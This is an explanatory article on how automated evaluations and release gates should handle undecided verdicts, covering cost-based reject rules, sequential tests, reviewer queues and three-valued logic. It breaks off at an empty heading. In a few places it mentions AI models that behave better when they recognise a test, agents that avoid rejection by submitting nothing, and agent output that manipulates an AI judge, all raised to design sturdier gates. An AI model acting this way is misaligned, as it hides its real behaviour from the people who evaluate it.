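# Undecided verdicts in automated evaluation: when to defer a judgement and what the delay costs

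## What an undecided verdict is, and the two risks it trades

An automated evaluation is a program or procedure that examines software, an AI model or a model's output and returns a verdict, usually pass or fail. Companies often tie the verdict directly to an action, so a passing version goes out to customers and a failing one goes back to the engineers. An undecided verdict records that the evaluation supports neither answer.

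Suppose a release check allows a failure rate of at most 1%, and the system under test has completed 100 runs without a failure. That isn't enough evidence for a pass, because a system that fails 2% of the time would still complete 100 runs without a failure about 13% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, says a tester needs 299 clean runs to keep the chance of certifying wrongly at that limit below 5%. There is even less evidence for a fail, since nobody has seen a failure and a flawless system would produce the same record. This reasoning also assumes that the check would have detected a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers who see "zero events" to ask how thorough the detection was, as well as how many patients the researchers followed and for how long.

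A check of this kind is a gate, meaning that its result determines whether a release or some other action may proceed. Some gates compare an output with a known right answer. Open-ended work has no single right answer, so a judge has to decide each result, and the judge is often another AI (Epstein, 2026, *Thumb on the scale*). An AI judge is a language model that grades other models' outputs.

If the release team records a pass after 100 runs, it risks false confidence, where people rely on a definite verdict that the evidence does not support. If it keeps testing, it adds to governance latency, the time between the need for a decision and a verdict that can support it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar choice for developers, who can spend more time and resources on testing or deploy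 with some kinds of failure still undiscovered. Testing time is only part of the delay. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which deals with AI in robots, proposes also measuring reporting latency and institutional response time, which faster tests do not shorten.

### Five reasons for being undecided

More testing reliably helps when the only problem is too little evidence, and it sometimes helps when results conflict. If a check did not run, the case is outside the evaluator's scope, or the question has no determinate answer, someone has to do something other than repeat the test.

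In the release example, the verdict is undecided because there is too little evidence. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, handled the same problem while auditing models that attach a probability to each decision. Brom put a confidence interval around each measured error rate, sorted the results into limits kept, limits broken and limits undetermined, and reran the undetermined ones with more random draws. Li and colleagues turn the idea into a stopping rule. After every test, their algorithm updates an upper bound on the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure nobody has yet observed, and the developer stops once the bound falls below a threshold. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it, whereas repeatedly checking an ordinary statistic until it looks good makes a wrong pass more likely.

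They also prove that, if the possible outputs are countable, the probability of a new kind of failure never rises during testing and eventually approaches zero, though this may take a very long time. Kaur calculates that for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 independent trials without a failure cannot double the odds that the true rate is half the feared one, so more testing is impractical for harms that rare.

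How to resolve conflicting evidence depends on the cause of the conflict. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a way to test world models (models that predict how an environment will change). It collects a verdict on each test under four configurations and records a two-two split as inconclusive. The runs are deterministic, so repeating the same four would reproduce the tie. A tester would need a new configuration or an explanation of the disagreement. For instance, one configuration may sample too few frames to catch the violation. Repetition is more likely to help when the conflict is due to chance. The release gate in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), a work on how AI agents recover from failures, can request a repeat for some ambiguous results while budget remains, but a repeat cannot override a hold caused by an incomplete record.

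A check may also not have run, because a device was unavailable or the configuration skipped it. *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* (2026) separately labels a blocked device, a blocked environment, a failed agent and an uncertain oracle (whatever is supposed to recognise a correct result). Someone can often repair a blocked device within the hour and rerun the test, but retrying on the same device before then adds no information.

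Other cases fall outside what the evaluator can judge. The standards body OASIS distinguished two kinds in 2019 while drafting SARIF, a format for the results of tools that inspect source code. A result is "open" when the tool finds no violation but cannot prove there is none, so the programmer needs to give it more information. It is "review" when the tool is not sophisticated enough to check the rule, and the programmer has to inspect the code in person. *FinVerify* (2026), a verification system for financial agents, abstains when none of its checks applies to a claim. *FactReview* (2026), which checks claims in scientific papers, labels a claim "Unverified" in the same situation.

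An evaluator may be unable to reach a verdict because it lacks access rather than skill. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) describes an audit of record systems that returns "indeterminate" when the auditor cannot establish what the audit needs. Case observes that privacy, security and trade-secret constraints often lead to this result, and insists on keeping it separate from a pass, since otherwise a system that nobody can examine would look like one that conforms. A vendor could then improve its results by disclosing less.

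Finally, the question itself may have no definite answer. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asks AI agents to audit hospital records and allows two undecided verdicts besides yes and no. "Lack of Data" covers cases that more evidence could resolve. "Medically Ambiguous" covers cases that need expert interpretation even after a full review of the record. When a question has no definite answer, somebody has to choose a standard before a test can apply it, and the choice has consequences. Epstein compared ways of ruling on 378 player actions in wargames with an AI referee, holding the dice rolls fixed, and counted an outcome as changed when an action passed under one method and failed under another.

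Evaluators do not always identify correctly which of these situations they are in. In *READY or Not* (2026), which uses the same four verdicts, AI systems succeeded in 86% of the cases where they answered yes, 54% where they reported a lack of data and 34% where they reported medical ambiguity. Their average stated confidence fell much less, from 0.89 to 0.80. A model's reason is therefore worth checking before anyone acts on it.

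The opposite mistake is to record an undecided verdict when the evaluator already knows enough to decide. *Bounded Loops* (2026), on software that runs AI agents repeatedly until a task is done, permits its gate to report incapacity only when somebody has called the gate incorrectly or when a protected reference file is missing or unreadable. If the agent hands in an empty file, the gate must give a definite verdict. This seems right where the agent's job was to produce the file, because the empty file is then evidence about the work, and an agent could otherwise avoid rejection by submitting nothing.

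### What makes the state first-class

An undecided verdict is a first-class state when the system stores it as its own value, along with a reason, an owner, a deadline, a condition for resolving it and an interim default, which is what the organisation allows or forbids in the meantime. For example, the release check could be recorded as undecided because 100 clean runs are too few for a 1% limit. The test lead would own the case, with a decision due Friday. The release would pass at 299 clean runs or go to engineering review at the first failure, and outside users would have no access until a decision is made.

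Older testing standards already contain parts of this. The GNU Project's manual for its testing framework DejaGnu explains the rules of the POSIX 1003.3 standard. Every test must produce a result code, and a test that did not run must report "UNRESOLVED" rather than disappear from the output. A person then examines the unresolved tests, and the run does not count as finished until each has become a pass or a fail. These rules supply a value for an undecided result, a rough idea of who owns it and a condition for resolving it, but no deadline. W3C, which sets web standards, has a vocabulary for test results that includes "cannot tell", "inapplicable" and "untested" alongside "passed" and "failed". The POSIX rules distinguish reasons about as finely, using "UNTESTED" when nobody has written a real test yet and "UNSUPPORTED" when the system lacks something the test needs. Unlike those rules,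 W3C's vocabulary does not require anyone to settle an undecided result.

An undecided case that has no value of its own is usually recorded as something else, sometimes as a blank. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) examines a set of checks whose records look identical whether every check ran and found nothing or no check ran at all. It proposes recording whether each check fired, ran without firing, or did not run. *Silent Success* (2026) adds that designers have to include the extra value deliberately, since normal operation will never produce it.

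An undecided verdict may also be recorded as an error. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a paper on matching patients to clinical trials, uses the same symbol when an AI judge reaches no decision, when the software cannot read an output, and when the model malfunctions. Someone who finds that symbol in the log cannot tell whether the case needs a doctor's review or a technical fix.

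An undecided verdict is probably hardest to notice when it is recorded as a middling or low score. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026) describes evaluation tools that count "Yes" as 1, "No" as 0 and "Unsure" as 0.5. Under a simple average, ten statements the judge is unsure about earn the same score as five confirmed and five refuted. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, warn that forcing a score onto every case makes missing evidence look like performance. In their simulation, 18 of 72 units lacked the data for a sound comparison, and they reported those units as abstentions instead of scoring them. They use "not detected" only for comparisons that had enough data to detect something.

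### Deferrals and closing non-verdicts

A deferral is an undecided verdict that keeps the case open for a later test or another judge. A closing non-verdict ends the case without an answer. Scottish criminal courts did this with "not proven", which freed the accused, and auditors do it when they disclaim an opinion on a company's accounts. Abstention is a narrower term for a model's refusal to judge an item, whatever happens to the item next.

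An organisation cannot tell from the label alone which of the two it has. UNRESOLVED under the POSIX rules is a deferral because the run cannot finish until someone resolves it. W3C's "cannot tell" could be either, depending on whether anyone picks the case up again. A deferral with no owner and no deadline tends to become a closing non-verdict by neglect, and its evidence loses value while it waits. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, point out that confidence in a decision decays unless someone renews the evidence, because users adapt and developers retrain their models. After a few months, the 100 clean runs may come from a version that no longer exists.

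### Interim defaults and who pays for them

While the verdict is undecided, the organisation still needs a way to handle the release. It can treat the case as a fail, treat it as a pass, or allow the release with conditions. If nobody chooses one of these, the software's default settings determine what happens.

GitHub, a platform on which programmers propose changes to shared code, uses both simple defaults. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, when a filter skips a whole workflow, its required checks stay "pending" and block the change. When a condition skips a single job within a workflow, that job reports "Success". GitHub's *Status checks* confirms that a skipped job does not block a change, even if it is a required check.

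Treating an undecided case as a fail harms the people who are waiting. In GitHub's own example, a programmer edits a file unrelated to a required test, so the test never starts and the change stays blocked, with a notice that the platform is waiting for a status. With a medical or safety product, the people waiting would include those it might have helped. The harm is harder to spot when the results don't show which verdicts were set by default. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026) compares AI systems that review scientific papers, and it counts ambiguous reviews as rejections when extracting verdicts. The paper acknowledges that this may inflate the reject rate of systems that write balanced reviews.

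Treating an undecided verdict as a pass moves the risk to users and third parties, who usually had no part in the decision. It also removes most of the benefit of being undecided, because the release reaches the same people as it would under a pass and only the record differs. On GitHub, a job that depends on a failed job is itself skipped and may not block the change, so a failure at one step can look like a success at the next. For this reason *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which concerns records of what AI agents did, requires a check for missing evidence to fail outright instead of reporting "skipped" or "neutral". In *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*, the testing company CircleCI explains that it likewise dropped a plan to report skipped jobs as successes, so that nobody could bypass a required check by skipping it.

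When the evidence falls short, a release can still be allowed with conditions. Srivastava and Sah list "compensating controls" among the options for an organisation in this position, and for a software release these could be a small group of users, close monitoring and a quick way to withdraw the system. The operator pays for the monitoring, the small group carries the remaining risk, and everyone else waits. The limited release can also supply some of the missing runs, although its users may give the system different tasks from those it will be given later. Li and colleagues extend their method to handle this kind of mismatch. Conditions help much less when the feared failure is irreversible, because withdrawing the system afterwards does not undo the harm.

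## When deferring costs less than deciding

An evaluator with too little evidence can pass the system, fail it or defer, and each choice has an expected cost. Suppose passing an unsafe system costs 100, failing a safe one costs 10 and deferring costs 4, in whatever unit the organisation uses. The cost of deferring covers a reviewer's time and the delay, and we assume for now that the reviewer always finds the right answer. Let p be the probability, given the evidence so far, that the system is unsafe.

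### Chow's rule

If passing an unsafe system costs 100, failing a safe one costs 10, and deferring costs 4, then the best choice depends on p, the probability that the system is unsafe. The expected cost is 100p for a pass and 10(1 − p) for a fail. Passing is therefore better than deferring when p is below 0.04, and failing is better when p is above 0.6. Between those values, deferring has the lowest expected cost. At p = 0.2, for instance, the expected cost is 20 for a pass and 8 for a fail, compared with 4 for a deferral.

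This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) put weights on errors, rejections and correct readings and looked for the machine with the lowest overall risk. The best-known version dates from 1970 and assigns the same cost to every error. In the notation of *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, and the machine answers only when its answer has a probability of being right above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the answer has to be more than 80% likely to be right. The machine answers whether that probability is 88% or 96%, so an evaluator needs to know only which side of the cut-off a case is on.

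*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the formulas for errors with different costs. If a false pass costs a, a false fail costs b and a deferral costs d, the evaluator should pass an item when p, the probability that it deserves to fail, is below d/a, and fail it when p is above 1 − d/b. The evaluator should defer between these cut-offs, but there is a gap between them only if d is less than ab/(a + b), a ceiling that Hu credits to earlier work by Pietraszek. When a is 100 and b is 10, the ceiling is 100 × 10/110, or about 9.1. Passing and failing each cost this much on average when p is 10/110, about 0.09. At any other p, the better of the two choices costs less, so a deferral that costs more than 9.1 is never worthwhile.

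The ceiling is always lower than the cost of the less costly error. If a false pass cost 10,000 instead of 100, the ceiling would rise only from 9.1 to 9.99, because the team could fail the system at a cost of at most 10. A more severe danger mainly lowers the probability of danger at which a pass is still acceptable, here from 4% to 0.04%. A high-cost deferral makes sense only when both errors have high costs, as with a medical product that might either injure patients or save them.

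With other costs, deferring may never be worthwhile. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, trained a small neural network to diagnose diabetes using the records of 768 women, then tried seven sets of costs, all with a deferral cost of 12.5. In four of the seven, deferring was not worthwhile for any patient. In those four, an error cost 25 or 50 and a correct diagnosis had a benefit of 25 to 400. Deferring became worthwhile once Tortorella at least doubled the cost of errors. At the highest costs, the best rule deferred 70% of the diabetic patients and 57% of the healthy ones. The calculation probably understates the value of deferring, because it gives deferred patients none of the benefit of a correct diagnosis, even though the next test would often provide one.

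The same reasoning works for more than two verdicts. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general rule, which is to find the verdict with the lowest expected loss and defer if that loss is higher than the loss assigned to deferring.

### How waiting narrows the range

Deferral usually costs more the longer the wait. Suppose the cost of 4 in the original example consists of a review fee of 2 plus 1 for each of the two days the case stayed open.

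| Expected wait | Cost of deferring | Defer when p is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 2 | 0.02 and 0.80 |
| 2 days | 4 | 0.04 and 0.60 |
| 4 days | 6 | 0.06 and 0.40 |
| 6 days | 8 | 0.08 and 0.20 |
| 7 days | 9 | 0.09 and 0.10 |
| 8 days | 10 | no value |

The range in which deferring costs less than deciding closes after about seven days, when the total cost of deferring reaches 9.1. Each day raises the lower cut-off by one percentage point and reduces the upper one by ten, because a day's delay costs little compared with a false pass but a lot compared with a false fail. With these costs, a slow review process should mainly lead a team to fail more systems outright.

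The choice to defer should depend only on the delay still to come. A case that has been open for a week has already cost 7 in delay, and no verdict will recover that. If the reviewer will probably finish tomorrow, one more day costs 1, and waiting is worthwhile over a wide range of p. If the reviewer still needs nine or ten days, the team should decide now, even if the case arrived this morning. A deadline on an undecided verdict is most useful as a date for redoing this calculation.

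A flat daily charge also doesn't account for whether the release is blocked or in use during the review. If it stays blocked, waiting does harm only if the system is safe, since an unsafe one should be blocked anyway. Hu's general formulas allow for this by letting the cost of deferral depend on whether the system is safe. For a two-day wait with the release blocked, the range is about 0.04 to 0.75. If the release stays in use and an unsafe one does 10 of damage a day, the range shrinks to about 0.025 to 0.27, so the team should fail many systems that would otherwise have been worth investigating.

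### The interval rule

Chow's rule requires p, but most test reports give only a measured failure rate and perhaps a confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the results. Brom's three-way sorting of limits relied on such intervals. The system passes if the whole interval is on the good side of the limit and fails if it is all on the bad side. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

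Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Update Counts*, applied this rule at Meta AI to methods for editing the facts stored in a language model. They also use "undefined" for a missing or invalid measurement. An acceptable method could worsen the model's unrelated behaviour by at most 5 percentage points. One method worsened it by 4.64 points on average, with an interval from 3.08 to 6.42, so the result was inconclusive. It would have passed if judged on the average alone. The researchers chose the limit before they saw any outcomes, which matters because the same method would have passed under any limit above 6.42. Measurement laboratories sometimes allow for uncertainty by tightening the limit instead, using a margin called a guard band.

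A system with failure rate f completes n runs without a failure with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on f is the value at which that probability falls to 5%, roughly 3/n. After 100 clean runs the bound is about 3%, so the interval runs from 0 to 3% and includes the release check's 1% limit. *Probabilistic Sensing, Deterministic Authority* (Besanson, 2026) reports a bound of 1.98% for 150 cases without an error. The bound first drops below 1% at Kaur's 299 clean runs. A single failure would raise the requirement to 473 runs.

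A system therefore can never pass a test of 100 runs at this limit. With three failures or fewer the result is inconclusive, and with four or more the 95% lower bound is above 1% and the system fails. A team should notice this before it sets up a gate with 100 runs.

The interval rule ignores costs, and 95% confidence is not the same as p = 0.05. To get p from the runs, the team also has to say what it believed before testing. Suppose someone initially thought every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. After 100 clean runs, they would think there was a 36% chance that the true rate exceeded 1%, so under Chow's rule with the original costs they would defer. After 320 clean runs, that chance would fall to 4% and they could pass the system. This number is close to the interval rule's 299 only because of the costs in the example. If deferring cost 1 instead of 4, they would need 458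 clean runs. A team with good reason to trust the system, such as a long record with similar versions, would start from a lower p and need fewer.

### Wald's test

A test with a fixed number of runs can waste many of them. QuantEcon's lecture on statistics for economists, *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, describes how this problem arose during the Second World War, when the US Navy compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs. The standard advice was to choose a number of firings, perhaps 1,000, and to prefer design A if it won more than 53% and design B if A won less than 47%. Between those figures, the Navy could call neither design superior. Garret Schuyler, a naval captain, objected that an experienced officer would often see the answer after a few hundred or a few thousand rounds.

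In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), the statistician Abraham Wald presents his sequential probability ratio test. After each observation, the tester accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, or defers the decision and makes another observation.

To use it, the tester chooses a good failure rate and a bad one, say 1% and 5%. The tester also chooses an acceptable chance of failing a good system (α in QuantEcon's notation) and of passing a bad one (β), say 5% each. The tester then tracks the probability of the results so far if the true rate is 5%, divided by their probability if it is 1%. This ratio starts at 1. A clean run multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and a failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5. Testing continues until the ratio either reaches (1 − β)/α, which is 19, and the system fails, or drops to β/(1 − α), which is 1/19, and the system passes.

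After 72 clean runs in a row, the ratio falls just below 1/19 and the system passes. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 5, which takes about 39 more clean runs to undo. Two failures in the first eight runs are enough to fail the system. A fixed-length test with the same protection against both mistakes would need 181 runs and allow up to four failures.

Wald's test is closely related to Chow's rule. Coleman's version of *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* presents it as a repeated choice between accepting one hypothesis, accepting the other, and taking another observation at a cost. The best policy is to keep observing while p lies between two cut-offs, as in Chow's rule. In a simulated example where each error has a cost of 2, Coleman doubled the cost of an observation from 0.2 to 0.4. The undecided range shrank from 0.35–0.57 to 0.41–0.54, and the average number of observations fell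 from 1.4 to 1.2. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* shows that this policy is a sequential probability ratio test, and adds that Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved the test optimal in 1948.

The 72 runs and the 299 runs are not directly comparable, because the two tests treat a 1% failure rate differently. In Wald's test 1% is the good case, and a system with that rate should pass about 95% of the time, whereas in the 299-run test it is the edge of the bad case and the same system should pass less than 5% of the time. Wald's test gives no guarantee for rates between 1% and 5%. A system that fails 2% of the time, twice the limit, has a 23% chance of completing 72 clean runs, and will more likely than not pass eventually if testing continues.

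A tester could ask the original question with a sequential test by setting the failure rate of a good system at 0.1% and that of a bad one at 1%. A pass then takes 326 runs if none fail, slightly more than the 299 in the original test, and about 254 more for each failure. In return, a good system is less likely to be rejected. A system that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 26% chance of failing the 299-run test, where a single failure is enough, but about a 5% chance of failing the sequential test.

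Sequential tests save the most when the system is clearly good or clearly bad. ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2006), an international standard for inspecting batches of goods, puts the maximum saving at 85% of the average sample for very good batches. According to the standard, a classical sequential test has no upper limit on its length. The count of defects can stay in what ISO calls the "indecision zone" for a long time, especially when quality is near the middle of the range, which is a failure rate of about 2.5% in the test of 1% against 5%. ISO's plans therefore set, before inspection begins, a maximum number of items and a rule for accepting or rejecting the batch at that point, and the error rates are calculated with this limit included. A team that stops without a planned rule should record the case as undecided, because those error rates would not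 apply to a verdict it picked at that point.

Sequential testing saves runs but may not save time. ISO notes that sequential plans take much longer when each test is slow and many could run at once, as is often the case in AI evaluations. If a run takes an hour, 181 parallel runs finish in an hour, while 72 runs one after another take three days. At a charge of 1 a day, the total charge for those three days is 3. Running the tests in batches and checking the ratio after each batch would save fewer runs but give a quicker verdict.

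### Where the assumptions fail

All this depends on four assumptions, any of which may be wrong: the costs are known, the probabilities are accurate, the runs are independent, and the reviewer settles the deferred case correctly.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that cost information is usually unavailable in practice, so teams usually have to guess. Hu thinks the cost of errors may be clear from the application, but that the cost of abstaining is generally unknown. Only the ratios between costs matter, and a mistake about the cost of one kind of error affects only one of the cut-offs. If the team underestimates the harm of a false pass, it will pass systems too readily, but the upper cut-off of 0.6 will not move. A team can also infer the costs from its own decisions. If it defers at a cost of 4 rather than pass a system with p = 0.01,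 it is acting as though a false pass cost at least 400, and it can ask whether it believes that. Hu also mentions an alternative due to Pietraszek, which sets a limit on abstentions so that nobody has to estimate their cost.

A probability is calibrated if events happen as often as it implies. For example, about 3% of the systems with p = 0.03 should turn out to be unsafe. If 10% of them are actually unsafe, passing them costs an average of 10 each, and the team should have deferred them at a cost of 4 each. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

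Besanson found that scores of this kind were informative but not calibrated in models that read documents to check, for example, whether someone had recorded an approval. Besanson therefore chose the cut-offs using separate cases with known answers, aiming to let through at most 1% of the wrong values. An AI judge's threshold needs to be set in a similar way before it is used in a gate.

Skipping this step can raise costs substantially. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) studied a system that either returns a language model's answer or sends the question to an expert. They had the models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence. When all 20 of one model's answers to a medical exam question matched, the model was right only 79% of the time. They compared a policy that treated the share of matching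 answers as a probability with one that learned the models' real accuracy from the experts. On the medical questions, the first policy's excess cost over the best possible policy was 20 to 65 times as high as the second's. On mathematics questions, where agreement was a better guide to accuracy, the first policy was competitive with a more cautious learning policy.

ISO's plans, the 299-run rule and Wald's test all assume that defects occur independently, which is false when several runs share a cause. Suppose the 100 clean runs are 20 scenarios repeated five times each, and the system always behaves the same way within a scenario. There are then only 20 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate, measured across scenarios, is about 14% instead of 3%. Real repetitions probably fall between full independence and exact duplication. A model that recognises tests and behaves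 better during them would cause a worse problem, because more runs of the same kind would not reveal how it behaves in use.

The reviewer may also be wrong. In *Learning To Help* (2024), an older device should send a case to a second classifier only if the device's own chance of error is at least the second classifier's expected cost of error plus the fee. In the running example, if the reviewer gets 10% of cases wrong in each direction, the range in which deferring is cheapest shrinks from 0.04–0.60 to about 0.05–0.26. If the reviewer is wrong more than 28% of the time, deferring at a price of 4 is never worthwhile.

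Some deferred cases are never reviewed. If the release stays blocked, the organisation has incurred the deferral cost of 4 and failed the system anyway, which is worse than failing it immediately. With the example's costs, a deferral is worth considering only if there is at least a 44% chance that someone will resolve it. Besanson's system refuses the request whenever a reading is "unknown", so its undecided readings count as fails. In the noisiest test, where 30% of the statements in the documents were missing or contradicted, errors and gaps in one model's reading changed 103 of 700 verdicts, all from allow to deny. These changes were in the safe direction, but all 103 requests were legitimate.

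### When deferred cases share a reviewer

In most organisations, deferred cases share the same few reviewers, so each new deferral lengthens the wait for the others. So far we have treated each deferral's wait as fixed.

Suppose a reviewer settles one case a day. A new case with three others ahead of it will wait four days, so deferring it seems to cost 6 including the fee, which is below the ceiling of 9.1. But if four more cases join the queue behind it before the queue empties, each of them waits a day longer because of it. The full cost is then 10, and it is better to decide the case immediately, whatever the value of p. Teams that count only the deferred case's own wait will defer too often.

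Waits also rise steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. In the simplest queueing model, where cases arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the average time to a result in days is 1 divided by the number of cases reviewers can handle each day minus the number that arrive. If reviewers can handle 10 a day and 9 arrive, the average is one day. If deferrals rise by 10%, to 9.9 a day, the average becomes ten days, and deferring any of the cases in the example is no longer worthwhile.

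Research on "learning to defer", which asks when a model should hand a decision to a person, has only partly dealt with this. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) argues that earlier work mostly learns its rules from stored data and either ignores capacity or treats it as a single overall budget. Its method sets a long-run workload limit for each agent and enforces it through a queue.

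Saketos and colleagues count waiting time as part of the cost of deferring. In their main experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting case costs 0.03 per round. One question arrives each round, and there is a 35% chance that an expert finishes a case before the next question arrives. The system should defer only when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the cost of the review plus all the extra waiting the deferral will cause. In the last round, when no more questions are coming, their formulas imply that the system should defer an answer if the queue is empty and the answer has more than a 31% chance of being wrong. If seven cases are already waiting, the threshold rises to 91%. The threshold is higher earlier in the run because later arrivals would have to wait too.

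They compared this policy with others that ignored the queue. Accounting for the queue did not help when experts cleared every deferred question before the next one arrived, but when experts were slower, the policies that ignored it generally did much worse.

The experiments also showed a benefit of deferring that Chow's rule leaves out. The system gets evidence of whether the model was right only when an expert reviews the answer. If its accuracy estimate for some type of answer is too high early on, it stops sending those answers for review and the estimate is never corrected. The policy from Saketos and colleagues avoids this by using the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far, so it defers more at first. An organisation could achieve something similar by sending reviewers a small random sample of its evaluator's high-confidence cases, though these also take up places in the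 queue.

The model assumes, probably too optimistically, that experts are always right and that all questions take equally long to review. Saketos and colleagues acknowledge that the least certain cases may also be the slowest. The model also caps the queue at eight. When the queue is full, the system returns the automated answer, however doubtful it is. A release gate that worked this way would pass systems because the reviewers were busy. With the costs in the running example, a gate that cannot defer should instead fail any system whose p is above about 0.09.

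## How an undecided result combines with other results

A release gate usually runs many checks and combines their results into one verdict. Suppose a gate has ten required checks. Eight pass, and two never run because a test machine is down. The verdict depends on the rule for combining the results.

| Rule | Overall result |
|---|---|
| Pass unless a check failed | Pass |
| Kleene's conjunction (explained below) | Undecided |
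| Treat a missing result as a failure | Fail |
| Average over the eight checks that ran | 100% |
| Average over all ten checks | 80% |

The first rule counts only failures, so a check that never runs doesn't count against the release. If the machine had been down all day and none of the ten checks had run, the gate would still have passed the release. A team can therefore improve its chances of a pass by running fewer checks.

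Treating a missing result as a failure removes that incentive, but it blocks good releases whenever a test machine breaks. Engineers may also look for a fault in the software when the fault is in the machine.

With an average, the score depends on whether the denominator includes the missing checks. This release scores 80% if they are included and 100% if they are left out, so a gate with a 90% threshold could fail it or pass it. The range of possible scores is more informative. It runs from 80% if both missing checks would have failed to 100% if both would have passed. The release therefore meets a 75% threshold whatever the missing results are, and it is undecided at 90%. This applies the interval rule to missing results. Averages are still a poor fit for required checks, because enough passes can outweigh any failure.

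### Kleene's three-valued logic

The logician Stephen Kleene introduced this logic in the 1930s for statements whose truth a computation might never settle. It adds a third value to true and false. The table below uses verdicts in place of truth values, and the order of A and B does not matter.

| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | pass | pass |
| pass | undecided | undecided | pass |
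| pass | fail | fail | pass |
| undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| undecided | fail | fail | undecided |
| fail | fail | fail | fail |

"Not" swaps pass and fail and leaves undecided unchanged. Readers can check any row by replacing the undecided value first with a pass and then with a fail. If the result is the same both times, that result is the combination's verdict.

Kleene's conjunction applies the "and" column to a whole list of results. It gives undecided for eight passes and two missing results. If one of the eight had failed, it would give fail, and nobody would need to repair the test machine before sending the release back.

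When every check must pass for the overall result to pass, adding another check can never turn a fail or an undecided result into a pass. *Bounded Loops*, a paper on software that runs AI agents repeatedly, relies on this property when it adds an AI judge to a fixed test. Even if the agent's output manipulates the judge, the pair cannot pass anything that the fixed test alone would reject, so a bad judge can only add false rejections.

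Under Kleene's conjunction, an empty list of checks still counts as true, because nothing in it is false. Likewise, in XACML, the OASIS standard language for access-control rules, "and" returns "True" when it has no arguments. XACML also has a safer function, "n-of", which takes a required number of true conditions and a list, and returns "Indeterminate" if the list is shorter than that number. A gate that required ten passes in this way would be undecided on an empty list, and also on a list of eight results with two missing. To use such a rule, the gate needs its own record of how many checks to expect.

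Large test suites make undecided verdicts common. If each check independently has a 2% chance of being undecided and the rest pass, a gate with ten checks will be undecided about 18% of the time, and a gate with 50 checks about 64% of the time. A team with a large suite therefore needs automatic reruns or a shorter list of checks that can block a release.

Kleene's logic also doesn't account for how likely a failure is. Suppose each of the two missing checks normally fails 1% of the time, and a failure means that the system is unsafe. The chance that at least one would have failed is about 2%. With the costs from the earlier example, passing has the lowest expected cost when this chance is below 4%, so the team should release. If each check normally fails 5% of the time, the chance is nearly 10% and the team should wait. The conjunction is undecided in both cases, which describes the evidence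 correctly, but the team still has to weigh the costs to decide whether to release.

### Monitors that wait for a final answer

Kleene's table sometimes gives undecided when the answer is already settled. Suppose a system qualifies for release if it stores personal data and has passed a strict security test, or if it stores none and has passed a standard test. One system has passed both tests, but nobody has established whether it stores personal data. It qualifies either way, but Kleene's table gives undecided because each route is undecided, and "undecided or undecided" is undecided.

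Three-valued runtime monitors, which are programs that check a running system's events against a rule, avoid this by considering all possible continuations together. They return a pass when every continuation would satisfy the rule and a fail when every continuation would break it. Until then, they stay undecided.

A monitor cannot pass some rules while the agent is still running, because the next action might be a violation. If an agent must never delete a file without approval, the monitor is undecided until the first unapproved deletion and then fails the run permanently. Other rules can only pass during the run, such as a requirement that the agent ask for approval at least once.

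A monitor would stay undecided forever on a rule that the agent must eventually answer every request. It can't report a violation, because the agent might still answer an open request, and it can't confirm that the rule holds, because a new request might still arrive. A ten-second limit on each answer would let the monitor detect a violation.

A definite verdict from such a monitor never needs to be reversed. In a release gate, however, many safety rules would never pass, so the team has to choose a narrower claim that testing can settle, such as no unapproved deletions in 1,000 tasks.

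### TTCN-3 and the worst verdict so far

TTCN-3 is a test language used mainly for telecommunications equipment. *ES 201 873-1 V4.13.1* (2021), from the European standards body ETSI, defines five verdicts: "none", "pass", "inconc" for inconclusive, "fail" and "error". A test case can have several components running in parallel, each with its own verdict. That verdict starts at "none", and a new one replaces it only if it is further along in that list. The test system combines the components' verdicts by the same rule. The edition from the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU (2003), already has a section on "overwriting rules".

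One inconclusive component therefore makes the whole test case inconclusive, even if all the others pass. A later pass cannot change that verdict, but a later failure can still change it to "fail". Only the test system can set "error", for example when a test case exceeds its time limit, and no other verdict can override it.

The order puts "none" below "pass", so a test case in which no component sets a verdict returns "none" and does not pass. But if eight components pass and two stay at "none", the result is a pass. To get an inconclusive result, the test's author has to set "inconc" explicitly when a component cannot finish. An ETSI sample program does this when a component is killed during the run.

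### What an undecided rule could have said

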